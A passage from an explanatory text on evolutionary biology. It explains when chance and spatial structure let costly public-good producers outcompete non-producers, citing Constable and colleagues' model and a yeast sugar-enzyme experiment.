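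This advantage can outweigh a small cost of production. Rewriting Constable and colleagues' condition in terms of population sizes shows that producers are more likely to invade than non-producers if production lowers the birth rate by a proportion less than

ln(N_C/N_D)/N_D.

In a well-mixed population, chance can reverse selection only if the population is small or the cost is tiny. The cost must be below 0.7% if producers would increase the population from 100 to 200, and below 0.007% if they would increase it from 10,000 to 20,000.

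Spatial structure makes the condition easier to meet. In a population of many small patches with little movement between them, producers can bear twice the cost. Their patches hold more individuals, so they send out more migrants, and the limit depends on the size of each patch instead of the total population. In simulations with 10,000 patches, producers prevailed where the deterministic model predicted their extinction. The advantage disappears if the substance or the microbes spread too quickly between patches.

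Constable and colleagues compare their predictions with an experiment on yeast in which some cells produced an enzyme that breaks down sugar for the cells around them. Non-producers that started at 1% of the population on an agar plate became undetectable after about 800 generations. This result agrees with the spatial model, although the model leaves out some features of real yeast, such as the producers' ability to keep part of the sugar for themselves.

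The effect is real however costs are counted, but it could replace only a very small incentive. In the running example under the Moran process at β = 0.1, without an incentive, a defector is about 11% more likely to reproduce than a cooperator. Even if cooperation doubled a population of about 100, chance could offset a disadvantage of only about 0.7%.
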